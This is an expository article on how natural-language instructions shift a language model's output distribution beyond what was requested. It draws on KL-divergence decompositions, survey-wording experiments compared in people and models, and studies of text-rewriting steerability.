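# How instructions change a language model's outputs beyond what was asked

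## What an instruction does to the range of a model's answers

People steer large language models with instructions in ordinary language, such as "write a sad story", "answer in fifty words" or "be friendly". An instruction normally changes the thing it names, but it often changes other things too, such as the setting of a story, the vocabulary, the variety of the answers or how often they are correct. Researchers have measured these side effects in creative writing, simulated opinion surveys and commercial chatbots. To show that an instruction changed something beyond what was asked, they need to know what the model would have answered without it and how much of the change the request itself accounts for.

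### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model builds its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities each token had when it was drawn. A prompt therefore determines an output distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible replies, and the reply on the screen is a single draw from it. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, define the term this way and point out that nobody can write the distribution out in full. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V to the power L possible replies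 of length L.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favors likely tokens over unlikely ones each time it picks a token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. A fair comparison of two prompts uses the same temperature for both, but users cannot always choose it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the company's newer models.

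Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is minus the sum, over all answers, of each probability times its logarithm, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain, one bit for two equally likely answers, and two bits for four.

A user typically sees only one reply, so they can miss oddities in the distribution of replies. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model many times for a short biography of a made-up historic figure, and most of the figures were named Elara. Someone who reads only one of these biographies has no reason to find the name strange. Reif and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people revising prompts stopped once they had seen the behaviour they wanted a single time, or dropped a promising prompt after one failure.

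In commercial products, developers do much of the steering through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that they place before the user's message. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in *Lawfare*, includes an instruction to leave out bullet points, headers and bold type when a person asks for minimal formatting. System prompts also suit experiments, because a researcher can add or remove one sentence without changing the rest. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used this method on eight models. One version of the prompt named only a topic of conversation, and the other added the sentence "Please be friendly in your response", or the same sentence with another adjective. A separate model then judged which reply in each pair was, for example, more professional.

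In everyday conversation, the friendly replies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, were judged more professional in only 37.6 per cent of 500 such comparisons. If the instruction had no effect on professionalism, the figure would be near 50 per cent, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tries. But a developer who tried the instruction once and compared the two replies would still have had more than a one in three chance of wrongly concluding that it makes replies more professional.

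### The smallest change that satisfies a request

The baseline is the distribution of outputs from the same model, settings and prompt, but without the instruction under study. The requested change is the change in outputs that the instruction specifies. A side effect is any other change in outputs that the instruction causes.

Telling the last two apart takes care, because even perfect obedience changes the distribution. When someone asks for a sad story, the probability of happy stories has to shift to sad ones. Let S be the set of answers that satisfy the request, and p0 the baseline distribution. The least disruptive way to comply is to delete every answer outside S and scale up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. The resulting distribution, "p0 given S", preserves the relative probabilities of the answers in S, so a sad story that was twice as likely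 as another still is.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes stories that are either sad or happy and set either in a city or at sea, and a user asks for a sad one.

| Story | Baseline | Baseline restricted to sad stories | Observed after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| sad, city | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| sad, sea | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| happy, city | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| happy, sea | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

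Only a tenth of the stories now take place in a city. The user mentioned only mood, so the smallest change would have kept that share at half. Sad stories set in a city are now rarer than they were before the user asked for sadness.

To put sizes on this one needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(q || p), where q is here the observed distribution and p the one it departs from. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under q than under p, then average these logarithms over the answers in the proportions of q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If every observed answer lies in S, it splits into two parts:

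```
KL(q || p0) = Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / ( p0(S) · p0(y | S) ) ]     (sum over y in S)
            = −log p0(S)  +  KL(q || p0 given S)
```

The first line holds because, for an answer inside S, p0(y) equals p0(S) times p0(y | S). The second line moves the constant p0(S) term out of the sum, using the fact that q sums to one.

The term −log p0(S) is the size of the smallest change that satisfies the request, and it depends only on how rare satisfactory answers were in the baseline. The other term is the excess, which is zero only when the model makes that smallest change. In the illustration, the first term is −log2 0.30, or 1.74 bits, and the excess is 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. Nearly a quarter of the total change of 2.27 bits therefore went beyond what the user had asked for.

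Entropy would not have separated the change the instruction asked for from the excess. In the illustration, it falls from 1.88 bits to 0.47, but deleting the happy stories alone brings it down to 1.00. An instruction can also produce an excess without changing entropy, for example by turning a mix of nine sea stories and one city story into one sea story and nine city stories.

The smallest-change distribution was used earlier in controlled text generation, which tries to make a model's output meet set conditions. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) wanted to impose conditions on GPT-2, an early language model, without the degenerate text that training purely for a reward had often produced. They looked for the distribution that meets the conditions and has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. For a yes-or-no condition,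 this is the original distribution restricted to the outputs that meet the condition, then rescaled. The split of the divergence into the part the condition requires and the excess is a special case of a theorem they take from information geometry.

The same theorem covers conditions on averages, such as requiring that half of all texts mention a female character. The nearest distribution then generally reweights the texts by an exponential factor instead of deleting some. This helps describe the effect of requests like "be more formal", which don't divide answers neatly into compliant and noncompliant ones.

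Khalifa and colleagues used this distribution as a target for training a model. It is an idealised standard for judging the effect of instructions, because a model that receives a longer prompt computes new token probabilities, and nothing in that process guarantees that the acceptable answers keep their old proportions. We should therefore expect some excess change, and the interesting questions are its size and direction.

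### Where training narrows the answers

The model that receives the instruction has usually been trained in two stages. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and match human preferences. The split between cost and excess also applies to post-training, with "correct answers" in place of "sad stories".

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, worked on computer-checked mathematical proofs. Their target is the original model with its wrong answers filtered out and the relative probabilities of the right ones preserved. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, tends to miss this target by concentrating probability on some correct answers and neglecting others. They attribute this to the KL divergence that such training implicitly minimises, which penalises answers outside the target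 but hardly penalises ignoring parts of it. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had argued that maximising the reward alone unavoidably collapses the distribution, and that the widely used penalty for straying from the original model prevents this.

The excess defined above is also insensitive to the loss of rare answers, because it averages over the answers that the model still gives. If an instruction eliminates a kind of story that made up 5 per cent of the sad ones and leaves the others in proportion, the excess is only 0.07 bits. Anyone who cares about rare answers should count them separately.

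The share of the narrowing that comes from removing errors varies widely by task. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Olmo 3, an open model. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning, first among all of them and then among only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of instructions about format, 83.4 per cent of the lost variety was still missing among the correct answers. The figure was 38 per cent on the programming problems of MBPP and less than 10 per cent on those of HumanEval. So nearly all of the loss on HumanEval came from the disappearance of wrong programs, which is a cost in the sense used here, while most of the loss on IFEval was excess. The match with these terms is loose, since Karouzos and colleagues measured distances between texts rather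 than bits. Their IFEval result is still a clear case of what researchers call mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few typical answers when many others would be acceptable.

### Measuring the excess from samples

In practice, an experimenter estimates these quantities by sampling many answers without the instruction and keeping those that happen to satisfy the request. These are a sample from p0 given S, and the share kept estimates p0(S). In the illustration, a thousand baseline stories would yield about 300 sad ones to compare with the stories written on request. If only one baseline answer in ten thousand satisfies the request, almost none will remain for comparison, and the experimenter has to compare features of the answers with and without the instruction instead.

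It takes more than one draw to show that an instruction changed the model's answers more than it had to. The smallest change would set a sad story at sea half the time, so one such story proves nothing. But if the model wrote ten sad stories, the smallest change would set nine or more of them at sea only about 1% of the time.

Because free text has no obvious thing to count, Rauba and colleagues use similarity scores. They draw equal numbers of replies to the original and the altered prompt, and score how similar in meaning the replies to the original prompt are to one another and to the replies to the altered one. Then they shuffle the pooled replies at random many times and check whether the real grouping produces a bigger gap between the two sets of scores than the shuffled groupings do. A positive result means that the change of prompt had an effect, but a negative result means only that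 no effect appeared in these scores.

The test detects a shift but does not show what changed. To find that out, somebody has to sort the answers into categories, which can hide a divergence but never create one. If nobody had recorded where the stories in the illustration took place, the excess would have been zero. The choice of categories is far from obvious. One of the thirteen researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed had seen a model write stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked whether those count as similar. Accuracy scores are a particularly coarse way of sorting. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that changes which evidence a model selects for a claim without improving its final verdict.

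One remedy is to let a language model propose the categories. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) typically show a model twenty pairs of outputs, one from each version of a system, and have it describe the difference in plain words. A second model then scores fresh outputs against that description without being told which version wrote them. The researchers keep the description only if the scores distinguish the two versions. To test the method, they planted 36 known personas using only the prompt. In every run, at least one of the descriptions they kept matched the planted persona, even though the questions concerned other traits. On average, 65 per cent of the question sets revealed the persona.

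### What the request implies and what the baseline is

Two difficulties remain even with unlimited sampling. The first is that a request may imply more than it says, so the boundaries of S are a matter of judgement. Suppose the user had asked for a story to read at a sailor's funeral, and the model wrote only sad sea stories. If the request covers only sadness, it accounts for 1.74 bits and the excess is 1.00 bit. If it also covers the sea, it accounts for all 2.74 bits and the excess is zero. The total is the same either way, but how much of it the user wanted depends on how the request is read.

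Developers want models to infer what a request leaves unstated. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask that requests be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, while one who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. They also mention standards that users would not think to state, such as not switching programming languages halfway through a job.

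Models do fill in a good deal of this, but unreliably. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1 per cent of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. Success with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as success with stated ones. (Survey researchers know the problem from people, who also read more into a question than its words.)

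The second difficulty is the choice of baseline. Suppose another model's sad stories were mostly set at sea even without the instruction, with a probability of 0.27 for a sad sea story and 0.03 for a sad city story. Asked for sadness, it too sets nine stories in ten at sea, but the excess is now zero because the setting came with the mood. A reader may still want to call the move to the sea a side effect, and an experiment that only compares answers with and without the instruction will count it as one. The same difficulty applies to the result of Cho and colleagues. If the friendlier replies among Llama's neutral ones were already less professional, part of the drop in professionalism came with the friendliness. Orthogonality, a score from a benchmark on rewriting texts, raises a similar question because it measures the share of the observed change that lies off the requested direction.

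Baselines can also change when a model is updated. Yang and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to produce text that is easy to skim when the prompt did not require it. An instruction tested before the update may therefore have different side effects after it. A baseline can also already reflect a loss of variety. On a set of creative writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues counted the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories among 16 from the base model, and about 2.6 among 16 from the post-trained ones. An experiment that uses the post-trained model without the instruction as its baseline starts from 2.6, so its results do not include the earlier loss.

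## Survey questions: how wording shifts answers in people and in models

Survey researchers have measured how wording affects people's answers since the 1940s, mostly with split-ballot experiments. They divide a sample into random halves, ask each half a different version of the same question and compare the answers. Because the split is random, the halves should hold much the same opinions, so a gap too large for chance must come from the wording. Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that these experiments usually can't show which wording is better, because nobody can look up a person's true opinion.

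### Forbidding, agreeing and choosing the first option

In 1941 Donald Rugg reported asking half of an American sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. According to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75 per cent would not allow the speeches, but only 54 per cent would forbid them. The difference suggests that 21 per cent would have said no to either question. Rugg could not tell who they were, because each person heard only one version.

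This forbid/allow asymmetry has held up well. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 2014 project found it again in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages. However, its size depends heavily on the topic. Frankovic cites two American results from 1989. On marriages between blacks and whites, 19 per cent said the law should forbid them and 32 per cent said it should not allow them. On a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were nearly equal, at 34 and 35 per cent. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) describes a meta-analysis in which the effect was large on average but varied so much that some experiments should be expected to show the reverse.

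Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who repeated the forbid/allow comparison in the 1970s, also studied acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. They gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group the reverse. In their 1981 results, 59.6 per cent agreed with the first statement and 43.2 per cent disagreed with the second, though the two figures should have matched. People said yes too often here, but they say no too often when asked whether to "forbid" or "allow" something, so a general preference for yes or for no cannot explain both results.

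The order of the answers matters less. Kalton and Schuman found that people slightly favoured the first option when they read the options themselves. When an interviewer read the options aloud, people favoured the last one in some experiments, and order had almost no effect in others. In one set of four spoken questions, the first option gained about 2 per cent.

Adding a middle option has a much bigger effect. It raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. Some of that increase is expected, since the option is there to let people give a neutral answer. To separate the expected change from any further effect, much as the previous section separated the smallest change from the excess, survey researchers check whether the neutral answers came proportionately from both sides, leaving the balance of for and against unchanged.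 The balance held in Presser and Schuman's experiments but shifted in two of three experiments by Kalton and colleagues, so there the extra option also altered which side seemed to be ahead.

### Two explanations of the forbid/allow gap

One explanation is that the two questions mean different things, and respondents answer what they take the question to mean. Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, proposed that people who are indifferent to a speech say no to both questions because they want neither to ban it nor to endorse it. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this. Norbert Schwarz later developed the broader view that a questionnaire is a kind of conversation, in which people treat details of the wording as clues to what the researcher wants to know. Flusberg, Holmes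 and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that framing effects in general are a sensible response to messages that convey different information.

The effect of a question's wording can depend heavily on what a word means to the listener. In a related experiment, Schuman and Presser asked whether a person should be allowed to speak against religion, or should be allowed "the freedom to speak" against it. The second wording raised support from 65.8 to 71.7 per cent. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The added words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. The effect appeared only where freedom was an especially prominent value.

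The other explanation is that the difference arises in the last step, when a person turns an attitude into a yes or a no. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, Holleman concludes from experiments that people hold similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into the answer options, so the two questions are equally valid. In *Answering attitudinal questions*, Chessa and Holleman (2007) fitted a mathematical model of the answering process to responses to "allow" questions and tested it on "forbid" questions. The model predicted both answers and response times, provided that the threshold for saying "forbid" was higher.

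Suppose attitudes to the speeches run from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour), and people say yes to "allow" above +1 but yes to "forbid" only below −2. Everyone between −2 and +1 says no to both. Most people in this gap are near zero on Hippler and Schwarz's account, while on the threshold account many are around −1 and dislike the speeches, but not enough to back a ban. The accounts are compatible, since the harsher meaning of "forbid" is a good reason to set a higher threshold for it.

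### Nine models and five survey biases

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, ran the first broad test of whether models react to wording as people do. They took opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans and built 2,578 pairs of an original and an altered question. Some alterations were known to change people's answers. These covered acquiescence, forbid/allow wording and response order, as well as two changes to the answer options. Adding a "don't know" option draws people without a view away from the middle of a scale, and removing the middle option pushes answers into the mild options beside it. Other alterations were typing errors that should not affect people's answers, such as wrong letters, swapped letters, and words with their inner letters scrambled.

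The nine models were Llama 2 in three sizes, the chat version of each, a differently tuned Llama 2 called Solar, and two versions of GPT-3.5. The chat versions were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer. Each model answered every question 50 times with a single letter, at a temperature of 1. This let the researchers compare two estimated output distributions, as a pollster compares two half-samples.

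No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five biases. The table gives the average shift in percentage points for three of the models. A plus sign means the shift was in the same direction as in people, and "n.s." means it could easily be due to chance.

| Change to the question | Llama 2 70B, base | Llama 2 70B, chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for agreement | +7.3 | +11.1 | +5.5 |
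| "Forbid" for "allow" | −42.2 | +4.0 (n.s.) | +25.3 |
| Reversing the options | +5.1 | −0.5 (n.s.) | −2.7 (n.s.) |
| Adding "don't know" | +2.4 | +1.6 | −11.9 |
| Removing the middle option | +12.2 | +26.5 | +25.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's forbid/allow gap of 25 points was close to Rugg's 21. The gap is weak evidence that the model had learned anything about forbidding, because scrambling the inner letters of the words in the same questions moved its answers by 23 points. Every model's answers shifted with at least some of the typing errors. Even the base Llama 2 70B, which Tjuatja and colleagues considered the most human-like of the nine, shifted by 6 points on the forbid/allow questions when random letters were wrong.

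On forbid/allow, the three base Llama 2 models were 42 to 60 points off in the wrong direction. A likely reason is a preference for option A, rather than a response to either verb. "Yes" was usually option A in both versions, and a model that always printed A would allow everything and forbid everything, for a score of −100. *QSTN* (2025), which presents a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, lists a preference for the letter A among the known biases. The questions also add noise, because there were only 40 forbid/allow pairs and some were poor opposites. In one printed pair, the first version is about advertisers using facial recognition and the second is about employers using it.

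Preference training made the chat models less sensitive than the base models to most of the wordings that shift people's answers, especially requests for agreement and forbid/allow questions, but more sensitive to the loss of a middle option. It also made them more sensitive to typing errors, even though developers train chat models to follow instructions closely. Among 29 comparisons in which both the base model and its chat version shifted detectably, the chat version shifted more in 23, and its shifts were on average 81 per cent larger.

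People with firm opinions are harder to sway by wording. To test whether this holds for models, Tjuatja and colleagues measured how undecided a model was on each question by the entropy of its answers, scaled from zero to one. In seven of the nine models, they found no link between entropy and how much the wording shifted the answers. Their human benchmark was the direction of effects in earlier studies, and they did not run the altered questions on people, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether a given shift in a model is too large or too small.

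### A pull towards "no"

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concentrated on agreement and used 37,975 question variations, compared with the 176 acquiescence pairs in the earlier test. He also objected that the earlier test used phrases like "wouldn't you agree", because a plain yes or no to such a question can be ambiguous. His five models, among them GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt asked, for example, whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other prompts asked whether it was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed.

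In English, all five models answered "valid" less often to the yes/no question than to the neutral one, whereas acquiescence like that seen in people would have made them answer "valid" more often. Answers on the "no" side rose by 31 to 203 per cent. For GPT-4o they went from 37 to 63 per cent of all answers, a far larger shift than the roughly 10 per cent that Braun cites as the usual estimate for acquiescence in people. The effects in German and Polish were also large, but their direction varied by model. In German, "no" answers more than tripled for one model and fell by a quarter for GPT-4o.

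Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it implies. His main evidence is the question "do you disagree?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. He finds that four of the five models answered "no" to it more often than they answered "void" to the neutral prompt. But a consistent model should answer "no" as often as it answered "valid". GPT-4o chose the first option ("valid" in this example) 2,129 times under the neutral prompt, but said "no, I don't disagree" only 1,476 times. When answers are counted by meaning, all five models rejected the first option more often under every English rewording, including this one, than under the neutral prompt.

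That looks more like a tendency to disagree, or a problem with the baseline. The neutral prompt always named the "valid" option (or its equivalent) first. If the models tended to choose the first option, the neutral answers were already skewed towards "valid", and part of the apparent shift towards "no" is just the loss of that skew. Running the neutral prompt in both orders would show how large that part is.

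### The same altered instructions for people and models

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) supplied the human comparison that the earlier work lacked. They had people and five open models label texts, for instance by how offensive a comment was or which emotion a passage expressed. For each of the two tasks that people did, they wrote a basic instruction and nine variants. Some variants were meant to be harmless, such as reversing the order of the labels or misspelling one, while others were meant to affect the answers, such as replacing the labels, adding definitions or asking for care. Ten people labelled each text under each variant, and nobody saw more than one variant of a task. The models answered 100 times.

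Li and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. The average was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), at least partly because two groups of ten people differ a good deal even under identical instructions. The standard deviation across variants is therefore more informative, and it was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. For one model, Mixtral, reversing the labels on the offensiveness task gave a divergence of 0.48, and adding a conjunction to the list of labels gave 0.10. For people, the same changes gave 0.32 and 0.31.

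Some of the supposedly harmless changes did affect people, however. Reversing the labels shifted their offensiveness ratings by more than chance would explain, and misspelled labels shifted their choice of emotion. Of the 18 variants, 8 had a detectable effect on people. That count is probably too high, because the test treats every answer as independent even though each person labelled about twenty texts. Still, typing errors may matter to people, particularly in the answer options. "Be careful with your answer" detectably changed people's choice of emotion but hardly affected the models' answers.

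### Models of 2025 and 2026

In later work, the direction of bias has varied between models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 questions with a correct answer, such as whether a person who will probably be at a party might be there. Most models leaned towards one answer regardless of the question, yes for some and no for others. The researchers therefore scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions where yes is right and questions where no is right, so a model that always says yes scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 beat random guessing. Asking whether something was "not correct" instead of "incorrect" changed accuracy by up to 64 points. Most of the models were open, with GPT-5.4-mini among the few commercial ones, so these results may not carry over to the largest systems.

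Order effects persist as well, at least in small models. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scales for Phi-3-mini, the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper suggests the model's small size as one possible reason. Some researchers now cancel such effects by design. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares people's and models' ratings of the same short descriptions, puts every rating scale to the models in both orders. (Answer formats have side effects of their own, which a later section covers.)

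A 2025 study tested models with questions from the World Values Survey. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) summarises it as finding strong sensitivity to wording that mirrors human response biases. The resemblance depends on which human result is used for comparison. For example, *QSTN* lists recency, a preference for later options, among the biases of models. People sometimes show this bias when they hear the options, but they lean slightly towards the first option when they read them, which is the closer comparison because models receive the options as text.

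### How far the human explanations carry over

The idea that wording conveys meaning could apply to a model without any assumption about what it experiences. People use "forbid" and "allow" in different contexts, and a model trained to predict their text can learn the difference. Its answers would then shift with the verb for much the same reason that people's do. The "freedom" experiment suggests a test that a model would be unlikely to pass by chance, which is whether adding the word shifts its answers more in a language or setting where freedom is a prominent value. But meaning cannot account for the largest effects above, because scrambled letters and the label A carry no information about a question's topic.

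Hippler and Schwarz attributed the gap between wordings in polls to indifferent respondents. An equivalent is harder to find in a model, because repeated answers from one model all come from the same output distribution. The nearest counterpart is a question on which the model's answers are evenly spread, but in most of the models Tjuatja and colleagues tested, those were not the questions where wording changed the answers most.

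A threshold, on the other hand, translates easily into a model's probabilities. The simplest version adds a fixed amount to the log odds of "yes", whatever the question is about:

```
log odds of "yes"  =  lean from the content  +  shift from the wording
```

If the log-odds of a yes shift by 1 (in natural logarithms), a model that said yes 50 per cent of the time would say it 73 per cent of the time, while one that said yes 95 per cent of the time would move only to 98. Some evidence fits a shift that ignores content. Hasan and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which researchers measured a model's preference for certain answers by giving it an input with no content, then divided that preference out and improved accuracy considerably. But a fixed shift would also move undecided answers most, and Tjuatja and colleagues mostly did not find that pattern, so the shift would have to vary with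 the question.

The cause of the threshold in people has no obvious equivalent in models. Chessa and Holleman suggest that before agreeing to a ban, people look for extra arguments to be sure of their view or to defend it to someone else. A model that must answer with one letter has no chance to generate more arguments for one version than for the other. Models that write out their reasoning could do something similar, though when Tjuatja and colleagues let the older models they tested explain themselves first, the results barely changed. A model also doesn't have to remember options that an interviewer read aloud or feel awkward about contradicting the interviewer. Such awkwardness is a common explanation of acquiescence.

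The split-ballot method carries over to models better than the explanations for wording effects do. A pollster can't put both versions of a question to the same person without the first answer affecting the second, but a researcher can put both to the same model in separate conversations, hundreds of times, and measure the shift for each question. Survey analysts often distrust raw percentages and instead compare groups who heard the same wording, hoping that its effect is equal for all and cancels out. Kalton and Schuman report that this often works for people but sometimes fails. It is less safe with models, because one leans towards yes and another towards no, so two models can appear to disagree about an issue when they differ only in how they answer that form of question.

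## Rewriting a text: a request for harder prose also makes it more formal

Rewrites are harder to measure than survey answers, which come from a fixed list of options. A request like "make this harder to read" can change a paragraph's tone, length and vocabulary at once. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured these changes by treating each text as a point in a space whose axes are attributes of the text. A request specifies a move in a straight line from the source text to a target. A rewrite can stop short of the target or go past it, and any movement off the line is a separate kind of error.

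### Four attributes as coordinates

Chang and colleagues scored each attribute with a fixed formula, so that the errors they found would not be those of a second model acting as judge:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which roughly matches American school years. It is 0.39 times the words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the syllables per word, minus 15.59.
- Formality is the Heylighen-Dewaele score. Add the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtract those of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, then add 100 and halve the result.
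- Lexical diversity is the average number of words a text runs before the share of distinct words in that stretch drops below a threshold, usually 0.72.
- Length is the number of words.

They computed these scores for 8,303 passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps. They then rescaled each attribute so that the middle 95 per cent of passages ran from 0 to 1. For reading difficulty, 0 and 1 correspond to grades 2.8 and 12.9.

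The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four attributes, chosen at random, by 0.1 to 0.7 in either direction and left the fourth unchanged. The goals were sampled evenly, so "more formal but shorter", which is rare in real chats, counted as much as the common "more formal and longer". A template put each goal into words, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. The scoring used the same coarse steps, so a model did not have to guess an exact number.

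### Three scores for one rewrite

Let z0 be the source text's position, z* the target position, and ẑ the position of the model's rewrite. Let u be the requested direction, z* − z0 scaled to length one.

```
steering error  =  ‖z* − ẑ‖
miscalibration  =  (part of z* − ẑ along u)            / ‖z* − z0‖
orthogonality   =  (part of z* − ẑ at right angles to u) / ‖ẑ − z0‖
```

Each part is a length, so no score is negative, and zero is best for all three.

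In an example with only two dimensions, reading difficulty and formality, a source text scores (0.3, 0.3). The user wants harder prose at the same level of formality, so the target is (0.6, 0.3), but the rewrite scores (0.5, 0.5). It misses the target by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.22. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The text moved 0.2 on each axis, a distance of 0.28, and the 0.2 in formality was off the requested direction, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

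Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual movement. A score of 0.71 means the angle is 45 degrees, so the text moved as far off the requested line as along it. It does not mean that 29 per cent of the movement was in the requested direction. The score also doesn't depend on how far the text moved. A rewrite at (0.32, 0.32) scores 0.71 even though the text has barely changed.

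Orthogonality can be high even when the model makes only requested changes. Suppose the user asks for equal rises in difficulty and formality, with a target of (0.6, 0.6), but only difficulty rises, giving (0.6, 0.3). Orthogonality is again 0.71. The main test involves three requested changes at a time, so its orthogonality scores combine true side effects with unevenness in the requested changes.

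### Larger models get the amount right more often

Chang and colleagues tested GPT models from 3.5 to 4.1, the Llama 3 family, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. With one try per request, Llama 3.3 70B did best, with the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718. Its typical rewrite moved the text about as far off the requested line as along it. A step in a random direction in four dimensions would have a median score of about 0.91. The models got these scores even though the prompt included the instruction that they "MUST not change anything else", however awkward the result might sound.

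Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. It was also lower for larger or newer models in the other families, but orthogonality barely improved.

The clearest evidence of a side effect is that Llama 3.3 70B usually made a text more formal when the user asked only for harder prose. Chang and colleagues drew the model's changes to the texts as arrows, which tended to run from easy and informal towards hard and formal.

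Other requests specified changes to both difficulty and formality. The model's median steering error was 0.404 when the two changes followed the usual pattern in prose (harder and more formal, or easier and less formal) and 0.535 when they went against it. The largest GPT, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models in the study also had trouble with requests that went against the pattern.

One such request was to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. Llama 3.1 8B turned "well this happened last night" into "The aforementioned incident transpired last night". Over the whole post, the average word went from 1.1 syllables to 1.7, which alone adds about seven school grades to the reading difficulty.

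### Prompts, repeated tries and training

Chang and colleagues tried eight styles of prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. Some included concrete advice, such as joining short sentences, and others had the model plan its edits first. Giving advice and dropping the ban on other changes cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The ban itself lowered orthogonality a little at best, and it seems to have cost some of the requested change. (Instructions not to do something have problems of their own, which a later section covers.)

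Best-of-N sampling, which draws N rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With four tries, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, lower than the best single-try result of 0.429, from GPT-4.1. Llama's orthogonality fell to 0.673. The small model can therefore produce good rewrites, but it rarely does. Increasing N further takes much more compute for little gain, because each doubling of N, up to 128, lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031.

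Reinforcement learning can make the good rewrites more common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,072 requests, rewarding it for low steering error. The experiment covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was for a change in just one of them, so orthogonality here measures only side effects. The table shows the averages over 1,024 requests about new texts.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
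|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 tries | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by 60 per cent, but it did not reduce orthogonality. The paper's text reports 0.121 after training, but its table lists that number for the best of 128 tries by the untrained model and 0.160 for the trained one.

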